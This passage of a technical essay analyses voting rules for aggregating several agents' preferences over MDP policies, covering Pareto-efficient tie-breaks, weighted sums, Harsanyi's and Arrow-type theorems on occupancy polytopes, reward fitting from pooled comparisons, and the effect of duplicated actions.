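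The max-quantile rule has a similar problem when a conflict between some agents determines the lowest quantile. Suppose two agents want opposite actions in one state, a third agent cares only about another state, and no action affects which state comes next. The highest quantile the rule can give both of the first two agents is 1/2. Any policy that achieves this and gives the third agent at least 1/2 is a winner, even if the third agent could have had its favourite outcome without making the other two worse off.

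Alamdari and colleagues solve all these cases in the same way. Once the rule has determined the minimum return $v_i$ that it promises each agent, they solve

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i J_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge v_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

For approval, $v_i$ is the return agent $i$ requires if it is an approving agent, and 0 otherwise. For max-quantile, $v_i$ is the return at the quantile the rule has achieved. Suppose another policy $\pi'$ were at least as good as the solution $\pi$ for everyone and better for someone. Then $J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi) \ge v_i$ for every agent $i$, so $\pi'$ would also meet every bound and have a higher sum, which contradicts the choice of $\pi$.

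The sum must include the agents who do not approve. Otherwise, the second step could choose a policy even when another would give those agents higher returns without lowering anyone else's. The proof works for any bounds that some policy can meet, so if errors in the volume estimates make a threshold too high or too low, the policy remains efficient, though it may lack the approvals that the designer thinks it has.

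Several groups of agents may tie for the largest set of approvers. If the solver keeps the first group it finds, the result is efficient but may depend on the order in which the designer listed the agents, which violates anonymity. Maximising the sum over all the tied policies, regardless of which group approves them, avoids this unless the sums also tie.

The egalitarian rule in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments guarantees Pareto efficiency because it maximises the return of the worst-off agent, then that of the second worst-off, and so on. If it stopped after the worst-off agent, it would allow the same inefficiency as max-quantile.

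### The scale of the tie-break

A tie-break can undo a property that the main rule was chosen for, such as insensitivity to the scale of rewards. Rescaling an agent's rewards changes sums of returns but not approval counts. Under 0.9-approval, breaking ties by the highest sum of returns on the 0-to-1 scale selects half $a$ and half $c$, which gives agents 1, 2 and 3 returns of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.45. If agent 1's rewards are doubled and the tie-break adds up raw returns, the sum on the edge from $a$ to $c$ becomes $3 - 0.3s$, where $s$ is the weight on $c$. This sum is highest at $s = 0$, so $a$ wins and agent 3's return falls from 0.45 to 0.

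Alamdari and colleagues' reward normalisation prevents this. It subtracts the agent's lowest possible return from its rewards and divides the result by the difference between its highest and lowest possible returns. Doubling the rewards doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the tie-break is affine invariant. Their experiments compare the voting rules with a utilitarian rule that they find sensitive to reward scales, which means it adds up unnormalised returns. A tie-break that used the same sum would also be sensitive to reward scales.

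Another option is to break ties by Borda score. Quantiles don't depend on scale, and the score is strictly increasing in every return, so the proof of efficiency still applies. In the example, this also selects half $a$ and half $c$.

### Nearly efficient policies

Algorithms that round or search to a tolerance may return a slightly inefficient policy. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy $\epsilon$-Pareto optimal if no other policy gives every agent at least $\epsilon$ more, with at least one agent gaining more than $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary Pareto efficiency. The centroid in the three-action example is not $\epsilon$-Pareto optimal at $\epsilon = 0.1$, because playing $c$ about 85 per cent of the time and $a$ otherwise gives each agent 0.13 more.

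For positive $\epsilon$, the condition is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out a policy only if another policy gives every agent $\epsilon$ more. Playing $a$ 80 per cent of the time and $b$ otherwise gives the three agents returns of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Playing $a$ and $c$ half the time each would more than double agent 3's return without reducing the others' returns. But no policy gives all three agents 0.08 more, so the first policy still counts as 0.08-Pareto optimal. The definition also uses the same $\epsilon$ for every agent, so the agents' returns must be on a common scale.

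The mixed-integer program for Borda rounds returns down to multiples of $\epsilon$. If some policy gave every agent at least $\epsilon$ more than the program's policy, each agent would reach a higher level and the rounded score would rise. The program's policy is therefore at least $\epsilon$-Pareto optimal, and a second step that keeps each agent at its rounded level makes it fully efficient. Rounding can still produce the wrong winner. With steps of 0.2, the program chose $a$, which is Pareto efficient, over the true Borda winner $c$.

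A policy in the $\epsilon$-proportional veto core, a set of policies that no group of agents can block, need not be $\epsilon$-Pareto optimal, although Alamdari and colleagues say that it always is. The core's definition treats $\epsilon$ as a share of volume, so all the agents together can block a policy only if the policies they all prefer fill at least that share. Suppose every agent wants the same one of ten actions and the policy plays it half the time. Everyone could gain 0.5, but the better policies fill only 0.2 per cent of the volume. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this policy is therefore in the core but far from 0.01-Pareto optimal. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm for finding a policy in the core avoids this problem because it ends with the same sum-maximising step.

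### Every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum

A policy is Pareto efficient exactly when it maximises $\sum_i w_i J_i$ for some strictly positive weights $w_i$, which makes it easier to compare rules. Maximising such a sum guarantees efficiency by the argument already used, since any change that helps one agent and hurts nobody would raise the sum. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses this implication to show that certain learned policies are Pareto optimal.

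The converse depends on the polytope's flat faces. The possible changes in the agents' returns from an efficient policy are combinations of finitely many directions, one towards each corner. Because the policy is efficient, none of these combinations helps one agent without hurting another. A standard theorem on linear inequalities then shows that there are positive weights under which no direction raises the weighted sum. Luo and Pappas prove the converse for the efficient corners in the average case.

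*"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) shows that if the set of possible returns were curved, some efficient points could need a zero weight. For example, if two agents could have any returns on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the point (1, 0) would be efficient. But giving the second agent a small amount $h$ would lower the first agent's return by only about $h^2/2$, so with any positive weight on the second agent, some such trade would raise the weighted sum. On a polytope, the first agent's loss per unit of the second's gain has a positive minimum at such a point, so the second agent's weight can be positive but small enough that no trade raises the sum.

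In the three-action example, suppose agent 3 has weight 1 and agents 1 and 2 have combined weight $W$. Moving from $a$ to $c$ changes the weighted sum by $0.9 - 0.4W$, and moving from $c$ to $b$ changes it by $0.1 - 0.6W$.

| Combined weight $W$ of agents 1 and 2 | Policies with the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/6 | $b$ |
| Exactly 1/6 | $b$, $c$ and their mixtures |
| Between 1/6 and 2.25 | $c$ |
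| Exactly 2.25 | $a$, $c$ and their mixtures |
| More than 2.25 | $a$ |

Equal weights give $W = 2$ and select $c$, as Borda does. Plurality behaves as if $W$ were at least 2.25. The 0.9-approval winner, an equal mix of $a$ and $c$, is consistent only with $W = 2.25$.

The centroid is rarely efficient because it lies in the interior of the polytope, where a linear function can have its maximum only if it is constant on the whole polytope. So the centroid is efficient only when the agents' interests are so opposed that some positively weighted sum of their returns is the same under every policy, and then every policy is efficient.

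Varying $W$ is a poor way to reach a particular compromise, however. No $W$ singles out an equal mix of $a$ and $c$, and a tiny change in $W$ around 2.25 moves the outcome from $a$ to $c$. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prefer to minimise the largest weighted shortfall from each agent's best return, which is called Tchebycheff scalarisation. With equal weights on the agents, this method plays $c$ about 77 per cent of the time and $a$ otherwise, which gives everyone 0.69. Changing the weights moves the outcome smoothly along the edge. The method can return policies that are only weakly efficient, so it too may need a second step.

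Qiu and colleagues also point out that weighted sums can miss efficient policies if the designer allows only deterministic ones. Suppose agent 3 valued $c$ at 0.3. Then $c$ would still be efficient among the three pure actions, because $a$ is worse for agent 3 and $b$ is worse for the others. But $c$ beats $a$ only if $W$ is below 0.75 and beats $b$ only if $W$ is above 1.17, so no choice of weights selects it. If randomisation is allowed, $c$ is no longer efficient, because playing $a$ 65 per cent of the time and $b$ otherwise gives the agents 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35, which all three prefer to $c$.

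With several states, the same weights must apply in all of them, so voting separately in each state can produce an inefficient policy even if every separate vote is efficient.

### Harsanyi's theorem and where the weights come from

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at weighted sums in a different way in 1955. His theorem concerns a group's whole ranking of lotteries and assumes that both the individuals and the group rank lotteries by expected utility. If the group is also indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, up to a constant. If the group also satisfies the strong Pareto condition, preferring any lottery that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the weights can be taken to be positive. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof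 contains a mistake, which later authors repaired in various ways.

Each Borda winner maximises some positively weighted sum, but no single set of weights reproduces the whole Borda ranking, even for a given set of agents. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires an efficient rule to use fixed weights only if its ranking follows expected utility, an assumption that *Measure of Morality* (2025) states explicitly in its version. Borda's ranking does not follow expected utility. In the three-action example, $b$ has a Borda score of 1, and the policy that plays $a$ 44 per cent of the time and $b$ otherwise has almost the same score. A group that followed expected utility would be indifferent between these two policies and a coin toss between them, but the coin toss has a Borda score of only 0.84.

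The theorem still approximately holds when a group slightly violates the Pareto conditions. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that the group's utility function then differs from a weighted sum by at most half the permitted violation.

A more serious limitation is that Harsanyi's theorem applies to one preference profile at a time. Weights exist for each profile, but they can differ between profiles. For example, a rule could treat the agents equally when agent 3 values $c$ at 0.85 or more, and otherwise give agent 1 ten times the weight of the others. Its choices would always be efficient, but the rule would be hard to defend. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls a theory incomplete if it leaves the weights to the user in every instance, and argues for conditions that connect the choices made for different profiles.

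Relative utilitarianism is one way to complete it. The rule rescales each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1, then chooses the policy with the highest sum. This is the same as weighting each agent's raw rewards by 1 divided by the gap between its best and worst returns. If agent 1's rewards double, its weight halves and the choice stays the same. The weights must vary with the profile for the rule to be affine invariant.

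### Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

Maximising a positively weighted sum of known reward functions always produces an efficient policy. Developers of language models usually collect comparisons from many people instead, and fit a single reward function to the pooled answers. Ge and colleagues analysed this practice in a model they call linear social choice. Each candidate has a list of features, each voter's reward is linear in those features, and the fitted reward must be linear as well. Policies fit the model exactly, with occupancy measures as the features and the agents' reward vectors as the voters.

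The three-action example is enough to produce a failure. When each agent compares every pair of actions, $a$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $b$, and $a$ beats $b$, each by two votes to one. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the rewards that make these answers most likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, $a$ gets 1, $c$ gets exactly 0.5 and $b$ gets 0. We can now use this reward to compare two mixed policies.

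| Policy | Agents 1 and 2 (each) | Agent 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% $a$, 20% $b$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 55% $a$, 45% $c$ | 0.82 | 0.405 | 0.775 |

All three agents prefer the second policy, but the fitted reward is higher for the first. The fitted reward equals 0.2 plus 0.8 times the return of agent 1 (or 2), minus 0.2 times the return of agent 3. Because agent 3's weight is negative, raising its return lowers the fitted reward. When every policy is available, maximizing the fitted reward still selects $a$, which is efficient. If only the two policies in the table were available, it would select the first, which all three agents like less.

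Here the fit is wrong about policies that no voter was asked about. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting can also reverse a preference that every voter stated in the data. Their theorem covers every convex, nondecreasing loss function that somewhere falls below its value at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an incorrect value in the published proof and say that the theorem still holds after correcting it.

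Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why loss-based rules can violate Pareto efficiency in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When voters disagree about two candidates, a large difference in reward between them increases the loss whichever candidate gets the higher reward, so minimizing the loss in effect limits the reward differences. Comparisons that are frequent, or between candidates with very different features, have the most influence on the fitted rewards, while a unanimous preference between two nearly identical candidates has very little influence.

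They show the effect with a single voter and a fixed budget. In one version, the voter's reward vector is (0.1, 1), so candidates at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01) are worth 0.1, 0 and 0.009 to the voter. If the fitted vector must have length 1, the best fit points almost exactly along (1, 0), because this separates the first candidate from the other two as widely as possible. The third candidate then gets a reward of about −0.01 and ranks below the second, although the only voter prefers the third.

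A more flexible reward function does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem remains for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their counterexamples use more candidates as the reward function becomes more flexible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) adds that even a model that distinguishes every response can fail if the pooled preferences form a cycle, since giving each response a single number cannot rank $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$.

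Ge and colleagues also show that any rule with a linear output violates Pareto efficiency if it uses only the majority's preference between each pair of candidates. They restore efficiency by adding it as a constraint. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the candidates that a linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests.

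The 2026 papers propose fixes closer to ordinary training, and Hollender and Kraiczy's is to change the data. If the comparisons point in all directions of the feature space equally often and the two candidates are always the same distance apart, then fitting a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those absent from the data, provided at least two voters differ. Under these conditions, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted vector and its angle to the voter's own vector. If the fitted vector contradicted a unanimous preference, turning it towards the agreed direction would reduce every voter's loss. The distances may vary if they follow one bounded distribution that does not depend on the direction or the voter. If they depend on the direction, the fit can contradict a unanimous preference, but a designer can prevent this by rescaling every comparison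 to the same length. Equal coverage of directions is harder to achieve, because the occupancy polytope is longer in some directions than in others, so pairs of policies drawn uniformly from it will not generally provide it.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each candidate's reward deviate from the linear formula by a small correction, and use a linear program to find the smallest total correction that respects all unanimous preferences. The corrections don't help with candidates outside the data, so a second version also penalises mistakes by the linear part alone. They tested it on 500 questions, with five people ranking four statements written by a language model for each question. The linear part reversed 0.44 per cent of unanimous preferences, compared with 2.24 per cent for Bradley–Terry. It reversed 1.7 per cent of majority preferences, compared with 22.7 per cent for Bradley–Terry.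 These error rates are for the rankings used for fitting, and they suggest that reversals of unanimous preferences occur but are uncommon in such data.

For policy aggregation, a simpler remedy is to fit a separate reward to each agent's comparisons instead of pooling them, as Ge and colleagues suggest for recovering full rankings, and then apply any of the efficient rules above. The resulting policy is efficient for the estimated rewards, so its efficiency for the agents themselves depends on how accurate the estimates are.

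## Why independence of irrelevant alternatives fails for policies

Volumetric Borda guarantees Pareto efficiency, and the other rules need only a careful tie-break to achieve it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is much harder to satisfy. Suppose the occupancy polytope has at least two dimensions, and a rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking of the policies for any reward functions the agents might have. If the rule also respects the agents' unanimous preferences and satisfies Arrow's version of IIA, it is a dictatorship, meaning the group's ranking always follows one particular agent's strict preferences. Other conditions are also called IIA, and volumetric rules automatically satisfy one of them.

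### Four conditions with one name

Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking of two policies to depend only on how the agents rank those two. It holds the set of available policies fixed and lets the agents' preferences change.

Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, describe a related condition on the group's choice instead of its ranking, called independence of infeasible alternatives. The choice from a set of available policies must depend only on the agents' preferences among those policies. For example, if no inspector can visit two warehouses at once, the agents' opinions of such visits should not affect the choice.

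Contraction consistency requires that if the group chooses a policy from a set, it still chooses that policy after the designer withdraws some of the others, provided preferences stay fixed. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, write this as $S(X) \cap Y \subseteq S(X \cap Y)$, where $S(X)$ is the set of policies the group chooses from $X$. John Nash imposed the same requirement on bargaining outcomes in 1950, and bargaining theorists usually mean this by IIA.

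Psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 condition concerns the probabilities with which a single person chooses. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee must keep that ratio when juice is also available. For choices between two options, the condition leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Luce's condition does not restrict how a group combines individuals' answers, so a voting rule can violate Arrow's condition even if every agent satisfies Luce's.

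### Quantiles depend on what is available

Volumetric rules satisfy independence of infeasible alternatives by construction, because the return quantile $F_i$ is a share of the occupancy polytope's volume and the polytope contains only feasible policies. If an action becomes unavailable, the designer computes a new polytope and new quantiles, so the agents' opinions of the lost policies no longer affect the result.

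This recalculation is also why contraction consistency can fail. In the three-action example, volumetric Borda chooses $c$, but it switches to $a$ if the designer removes $b$, because the original comparison of $a$ and $c$ depended partly on how each compared with policies that use $b$.

Arrow's condition can fail even when the polytope stays the same. If agent 3's value for $c$ falls from 0.9 to 0.75, $a$ overtakes $c$ in the Borda ranking, although agent 3 still prefers $c$ to $a$ and the other agents' values have not changed. All three agents rank the mixtures of $a$ and $c$ as before. The only change is in how agent 3 compares policies that use $c$ with policies that use $b$.

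The ordinary Borda count has the same difficulty. Brandl and Brandt recall that the economist Amartya Sen distinguished in 1977 between two ways of applying it when only some alternatives are available. The narrow Borda rule counts points among the available alternatives only, so it satisfies independence of infeasible alternatives, but it violates contraction consistency. The broad Borda rule scores every conceivable alternative once and then picks the available one with the highest score. It satisfies contraction consistency because it always uses the same ranking, but its choice depends on how voters rank unavailable alternatives.

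Volumetric Borda, as Alamdari and colleagues define it, is narrow. A designer could make it broad by keeping the quantiles from the original polytope after withdrawing $b$. Then $c$ would still beat $a$ by 2.1 to 2. Agents 1 and 2 could reasonably object, since both prefer $a$ to $c$, and $c$ would win only because agent 3 likes it almost as much as the withdrawn $b$.

No scoring system avoids this dilemma in general. In the choice version of Arrow's theorem, Le Breton and Weymark combine independence of infeasible alternatives with a stronger form of contraction consistency, which requires that if the available set shrinks and some of the group's original choices remain, the group chooses exactly those. When agents can have any preferences, and any two or three alternatives can make up the available set, only dictatorial rules satisfy both conditions and the weak Pareto principle.

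That theorem assumes that a group may have to choose from two or three isolated alternatives, whereas a designer who can use two policies can normally also mix them. The strength of the independence condition depends on which sets of policies can be available. Suppose a new regulation caps the time the guard may spend at one post, which cuts a corner off the polytope. Because returns are linear, an agent's ranking of the remaining policies determines its ranking of the original ones. Independence then excludes no information, and the broad form of volumetric Borda satisfies both conditions. Le Breton and Weymark (2000), in *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences*, prove a comparable possibility result for certain smooth preferences when every available set is compact and has a nonempty interior.

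Withdrawing an action, by contrast, leaves only the face of the polytope on which that action's frequency is zero, and this face usually has fewer dimensions. On the edge from $a$ to $c$, an agent's ranking shows which end it prefers but nothing about $b$. Independence therefore excludes a great deal of information in this case.

### Do linear preferences escape Arrow's theorem?

Arrow's original theorem assumes that agents may rank the alternatives in any order, but agents who judge policies by expected return cannot. An even mixture of two policies falls between them in an agent's ranking, or ties with both, so no agent can prefer the mixture to both policies.

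Restricting preferences sometimes avoids Arrow's theorem. Suppose the alternatives are tax rates, and each voter has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. Then majority voting among an odd number of voters produces a transitive ranking and satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. Requiring preferences to be linear is not restrictive enough, as the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 and several theorems have since confirmed. Most of these theorems concern lotteries and expected utility, which in an MDP with one state are policies and expected returns.

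Sen's Theorem 8\*2, from his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, starts from utility numbers instead of rankings. It combines affine invariance with Hall and colleagues' version of IIA, which lets the comparison of two alternatives depend on their utilities. Brandl and Brandt explain that under affine invariance these utilities add nothing beyond the order of the two alternatives. Suppose an agent values $x$ and $y$ at 0.3 and 0.8 in one situation and at 0.1 and 0.2 in another. Multiplying the second pair by 5 and subtracting 0.2 gives the first pair, so affine invariance treats the two situations as equivalent when comparing $x$ and $y$. Requiring both affine invariance and the numerical version of IIA therefore in effect requires Arrow's version.

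Sen's theorem, however, requires the rule to work for all utility functions, including nonlinear ones, which leaves open whether a rule that handles only linear returns could avoid dictatorship. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) closes this gap. In its Proposition 3, the alternatives form a convex set of dimension at least two, and the agents may have any affine utility functions, meaning linear functions plus a constant. A rule is dictatorial if it produces a complete and transitive ranking for every such combination of utilities and satisfies the numerical version of IIA, the strong Pareto condition and affine invariance. An occupancy polytope is a convex set and expected returns are affine on it, so the result covers policies in MDPs with any number of states, as long as the polytope has at least two dimensions.

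Michel Le Breton had already obtained a similar result in a 1986 thesis, for lotteries over three or more outcomes. He worked with rankings instead of utilities, so affine invariance holds automatically, and his result needs only the weak Pareto principle. Like Mongin, he required independence for every pair of lotteries.

Requiring independence for arbitrary pairs of mixtures might seem excessive, and *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977) requires much less. According to Brandl and Brandt's comparison of these theorems, its version of IIA applies only to sets that contain every lottery over some of the alternatives, such as the whole edge from $a$ to $c$. But the theorem also requires that the group's own ranking follow expected utility and that there be at least four alternatives.

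| Result | Agents' preferences | Independence applies to | Pareto condition | Group's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen, 1970 | Any utility functions | Every pair, with affine invariance | Weak | Complete and transitive |
| Schmeidler and Kalai | Expected utility | All lotteries over a subset of alternatives | Applies only to pure alternatives | Expected utility |
| Le Breton, 1986 | Expected utility | Every pair of lotteries | Weak | Complete and transitive |
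| Mongin | Any affine utility functions | Every pair, with affine invariance | Strong | Complete and transitive |

Schmeidler and Kalai add a continuity axiom and state that the impossibility does not hold without it, but Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland (1980) showed continuity is unnecessary in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, a comment on their paper. The disagreement matters little for policies because neither Le Breton's theorem nor Mongin's requires the group's ranking to vary continuously with the agents' preferences.

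Brandl and Brandt also show that, with at least four alternatives and agents who follow expected utility, no anonymous rule satisfies both the strong Pareto condition and the milder form of IIA that Schmeidler and Kalai use. This holds even if the group's ranking may contain cycles, provided it meets conditions of continuity, convexity and symmetry. They reject a stricter version of IIA that would apply to every convex set of lotteries, because it is too demanding when combined with their other axioms.

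### How Arrow's argument works on a polytope

The proof of Arrow's theorem relies on decisive groups. A group is decisive for $x$ over $y$ if society prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever all the group's members do. The weak Pareto principle makes the set of all agents decisive for every pair. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, until only one agent is left.

The proof of Arrow's theorem first shows that a group with power over one pair of policies has power over every pair. Suppose society prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever everyone in group $G$ does and everyone else disagrees. Let the members of $G$ rank three policies $x, y, z$ in that order, and let everyone else put $y$ above both $x$ and $z$. Society prefers $x$ to $y$ because $G$ does, and $y$ to $z$ because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers $x$ to $z$. The agents outside $G$ could have ranked $x$ and $z$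 either way, and by IIA society's ranking of $x$ and $z$ depends only on how agents rank those two. So $G$ is decisive for $x$ over $z$, meaning that society prefers $x$ to $z$ whenever everyone in $G$ does. Similar steps cover the other pairs.

Now split a decisive group into two parts, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and consider these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
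| $G_2$ | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ |
| Everyone else | $z$ | $x$ | $y$ |

Society prefers $y$ to $z$ because both parts of the decisive group do. If society also prefers $x$ to $z$, it agrees with $G_1$ while everyone else prefers the opposite, so $G_1$ is decisive by the previous step. Otherwise, society ranks $z$ at least as high as $x$, and therefore prefers $y$ to $x$. It then agrees with $G_2$ while everyone else prefers the opposite, so $G_2$ is decisive. In both cases a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split leads to a single agent, the dictator.

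The argument needs nothing from the agents except the ability to rank three policies in every possible order. Le Breton and Weymark call three alternatives with this property a free triple. With linear returns, three policies form a free triple exactly when their occupancy measures do not lie on one line. To give the three policies any returns $v_1, v_2, v_3$ we like, we have to find a reward vector $R$ that solves

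$$\langle d_1, R\rangle = v_1, \qquad \langle d_2, R\rangle = v_2, \qquad \langle d_3, R\rangle = v_3.$$

Each occupancy measure sums to 1, so if one of the three equations were redundant, its occupancy measure would lie on the line through the other two. None of the three does, so the equations have a solution for every choice of returns.

Agent 1 values the policies $a$, $c$ and an even mixture of $a$ and $b$ at 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and agent 3 values them at 0, 0.9 and 0.5. An agent with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.25 for the three actions ranks the mixture first, then $c$, then $a$. Other rewards produce the remaining orders, including those with ties.

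Arrow's theorem thus gives every free triple a dictator, but different triples could have different ones. To rule this out, Le Breton and Weymark use a method that Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite introduced in 1979. Two triples that share a pair of policies must have the same dictator, since two agents who disagree about the pair cannot both get their way. To connect the pair $x, y$ with another pair $u, v$, choose two further policies $w$ and $z$ such that none of the triples

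$$\{x,y,w\}, \quad \{y,w,z\}, \quad \{w,z,u\}, \quad \{z,u,v\}$$

lies on a line. In two or more dimensions this is always possible, because $w$ and $z$ have to avoid only a few lines. Each triple shares two policies with the next, so one agent dictates throughout the chain. Every pair of policies belongs to some such chain, and the same agent therefore dictates everywhere.

With only one state, agents can rank the actions in any order, so Arrow's original theorem applies directly to three or more actions and implies that one agent dictates the group's ranking of them. It does not determine how the group ranks mixtures of actions. Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem needs a fourth alternative because, with only three actions, its milder IIA constrains only how the group ranks the actions themselves. A rule could then copy agent 1's order $a, c, b$ and still use the other agents' rewards to decide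 whether $c$ is nearly as good as $a$ or barely better than $b$.

### Why weighted sums do not help

Mongin's own proof takes a different route, which explains why sums of returns fail. IIA and the Pareto condition imply that the group's ranking of two policies depends only on the returns they give the agents. With affine invariance, the ranking must also agree with some weighted sum of returns, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, whenever the two policies' sums differ.

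Suppose agent 1 and at least one other agent have positive weights. Choose policies $x$ and $y$ such that agent 1 prefers $x$, everyone else prefers $y$, and the weighted sum is higher for $x$. Shrinking agent 1's rewards enough makes the sum higher for $y$, but affine invariance requires the group's ranking to stay the same. Therefore only one agent can have a positive weight, and that agent is the dictator.

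Relative utilitarianism avoids this reversal by adjusting the weights to each agent's scale. Mongin's Proposition 1 applies when the group's ranking follows expected utility and the group is indifferent between two policies whenever all the agents are. Under these conditions, a rule that satisfies even the numerical version of IIA must use the same weights for every combination of reward functions, whereas Harsanyi's theorem allows the weights to differ. Relative utilitarianism meets both conditions but changes its weights, so it violates the numerical version as well as Arrow's. Hall and colleagues give a small example in which dividing each agent's costs by their range has this effect.

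We can tell without calculating any quantiles that volumetric Borda must violate IIA, because it meets every other condition in Mongin's theorem. It ranks policies by a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. It satisfies the strong Pareto condition and affine invariance, and it treats all agents alike, so none is a dictator. Any rule that adds up some other strictly increasing, scale-free measure of each agent's satisfaction, without favouring anyone, would violate IIA for the same reason.

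The theorem does not apply to plurality and approval voting, because their rankings violate the weak Pareto principle. Two policies that receive no votes tie, even if every agent prefers one to the other. Both rules still violate IIA, because whether an agent votes for a policy depends on how that policy compares with the whole polytope.

A dictator's strict preferences always prevail, but other agents can still have influence. When the dictator is indifferent, the group can let a second agent decide, then a third if the second is also indifferent, and so on. Mongin describes such a rule for two agents, and it satisfies IIA, the strong Pareto condition and affine invariance. In the three-action example, this kind of rule chooses $a$ if agent 1 or 2 comes first and $b$ if agent 3 does, so it never chooses the compromise $c$.

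### The exception in one dimension

The impossibility disappears when the polytope is a line segment. This happens if only one state offers a choice and that choice is between two actions. Each policy then corresponds to a number $t$ between 0 and 1, its position along the segment. An agent with linear returns can rank the policies in only three ways: it prefers higher $t$, prefers lower $t$, or is indifferent.

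Majority rule satisfies all four of the report's axioms here. If more agents want a high $t$ than a low one, the group ranks policies from highest $t$ to lowest, and if fewer do, it reverses the order. If the numbers are equal, all policies tie. The ranking is transitive, and the comparison of any two policies depends only on how many agents prefer each. If at least one agent prefers one policy to another and none prefers the other, the group prefers it too. Majority rule is also contraction consistent, because a winning policy still wins when other parts of the segment are removed.

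This is really a vote between two alternatives, for which majority rule has an unusually strong justification. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts all combinations of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both alternatives equally, and responds positively to changes in votes, so that one voter's switch breaks a tie (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

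On a segment, volumetric Borda agrees with majority rule. The quantile of a policy is $t$ for agents who want a high $t$ and $1-t$ for those who want a low one. With $n_+$ agents of the former kind and $n_-$ of the latter, the Borda score is

$$n_+\,t + n_-\,(1-t),$$

which rises with $t$ exactly when $n_+$ is larger than $n_-$. Relative utilitarianism gives the same score, because returns on a segment, once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, equal the quantiles.

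Arrow's argument fails here because no triple of policies is free, meaning that agents cannot rank the three in every possible order. If three policies lie on a line, no agent can strictly prefer the middle one to both others, or both others to it. Any strict ranking must follow the line from one end to the other, so the rankings in the table used to split a decisive group cannot all occur.

The exception no longer holds once there is a third action or a second state with a real choice. The guard problem, with two posts and two actions at each, already has a triangular polytope. If every state is always reached, the warehouse problem's polytope has 1,215 dimensions.

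Higher-dimensional problems avoid Arrow's theorem only if the designer can rule out some reward functions in advance. Suppose all the agents agree that just two quantities matter, such as the incident-free time at each of two warehouses, and that more of each is better. They disagree only about the exchange rate between the two. Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule that adopts the ranking of the agent with the median exchange rate. With an odd number of agents, whenever that agent strictly prefers one policy to another, so does a majority. The ranking is therefore transitive and satisfies IIA, the Pareto condition and anonymity. With three such quantities, Arrow's theorem applies again.

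## How adding or removing actions changes the winner

Arrow's version of IIA holds the set of policies fixed and varies the agents' preferences. The set of policies can also vary, because it depends on which actions are allowed, and there is often more than one reasonable list of actions. Volumetric rules can choose different winners for two lists that make exactly the same returns possible for the agents.

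### A second copy of an action

Voting theorists call alternatives clones if voters rank them almost identically against everything else. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never changes the outcome, a condition Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates the condition with a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters may split their votes and lose under plurality.

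Suppose we add a fourth action $a'$ to the three-action example, and every agent values it the same as $a$. No agent can get a return that was unavailable before, but the occupancy polytope changes from a triangle to a tetrahedron, and a larger share of its volume lies near $a$ and $a'$.

Agent 1 finds a random policy no better than $c$ if $a$ and its copies get at most 60 per cent of the weight the policy puts on actions other than $c$. With one copy of each action, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so $c$ has a quantile of 0.6 for agent 1. With $k$ copies of $a$, the quantile is $0.6^k$, so adding one duplicate lowers it to 0.36. For agent 3, the quantile is $1-0.1^k$, so the same duplicate raises it from 0.9 to 0.99.

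The Borda score of $c$ therefore falls from 2.1 to $2 \times 0.36 + 0.99 = 1.71$. The score of $a$ stays at 2 because $a$ is still the best policy for two agents and the worst for the third, so adding the duplicate moves $a$ above $c$.

Neither of them wins, however. If a policy puts weight $s$ on $c$ and the rest on $a$ or $a'$, its quantiles are

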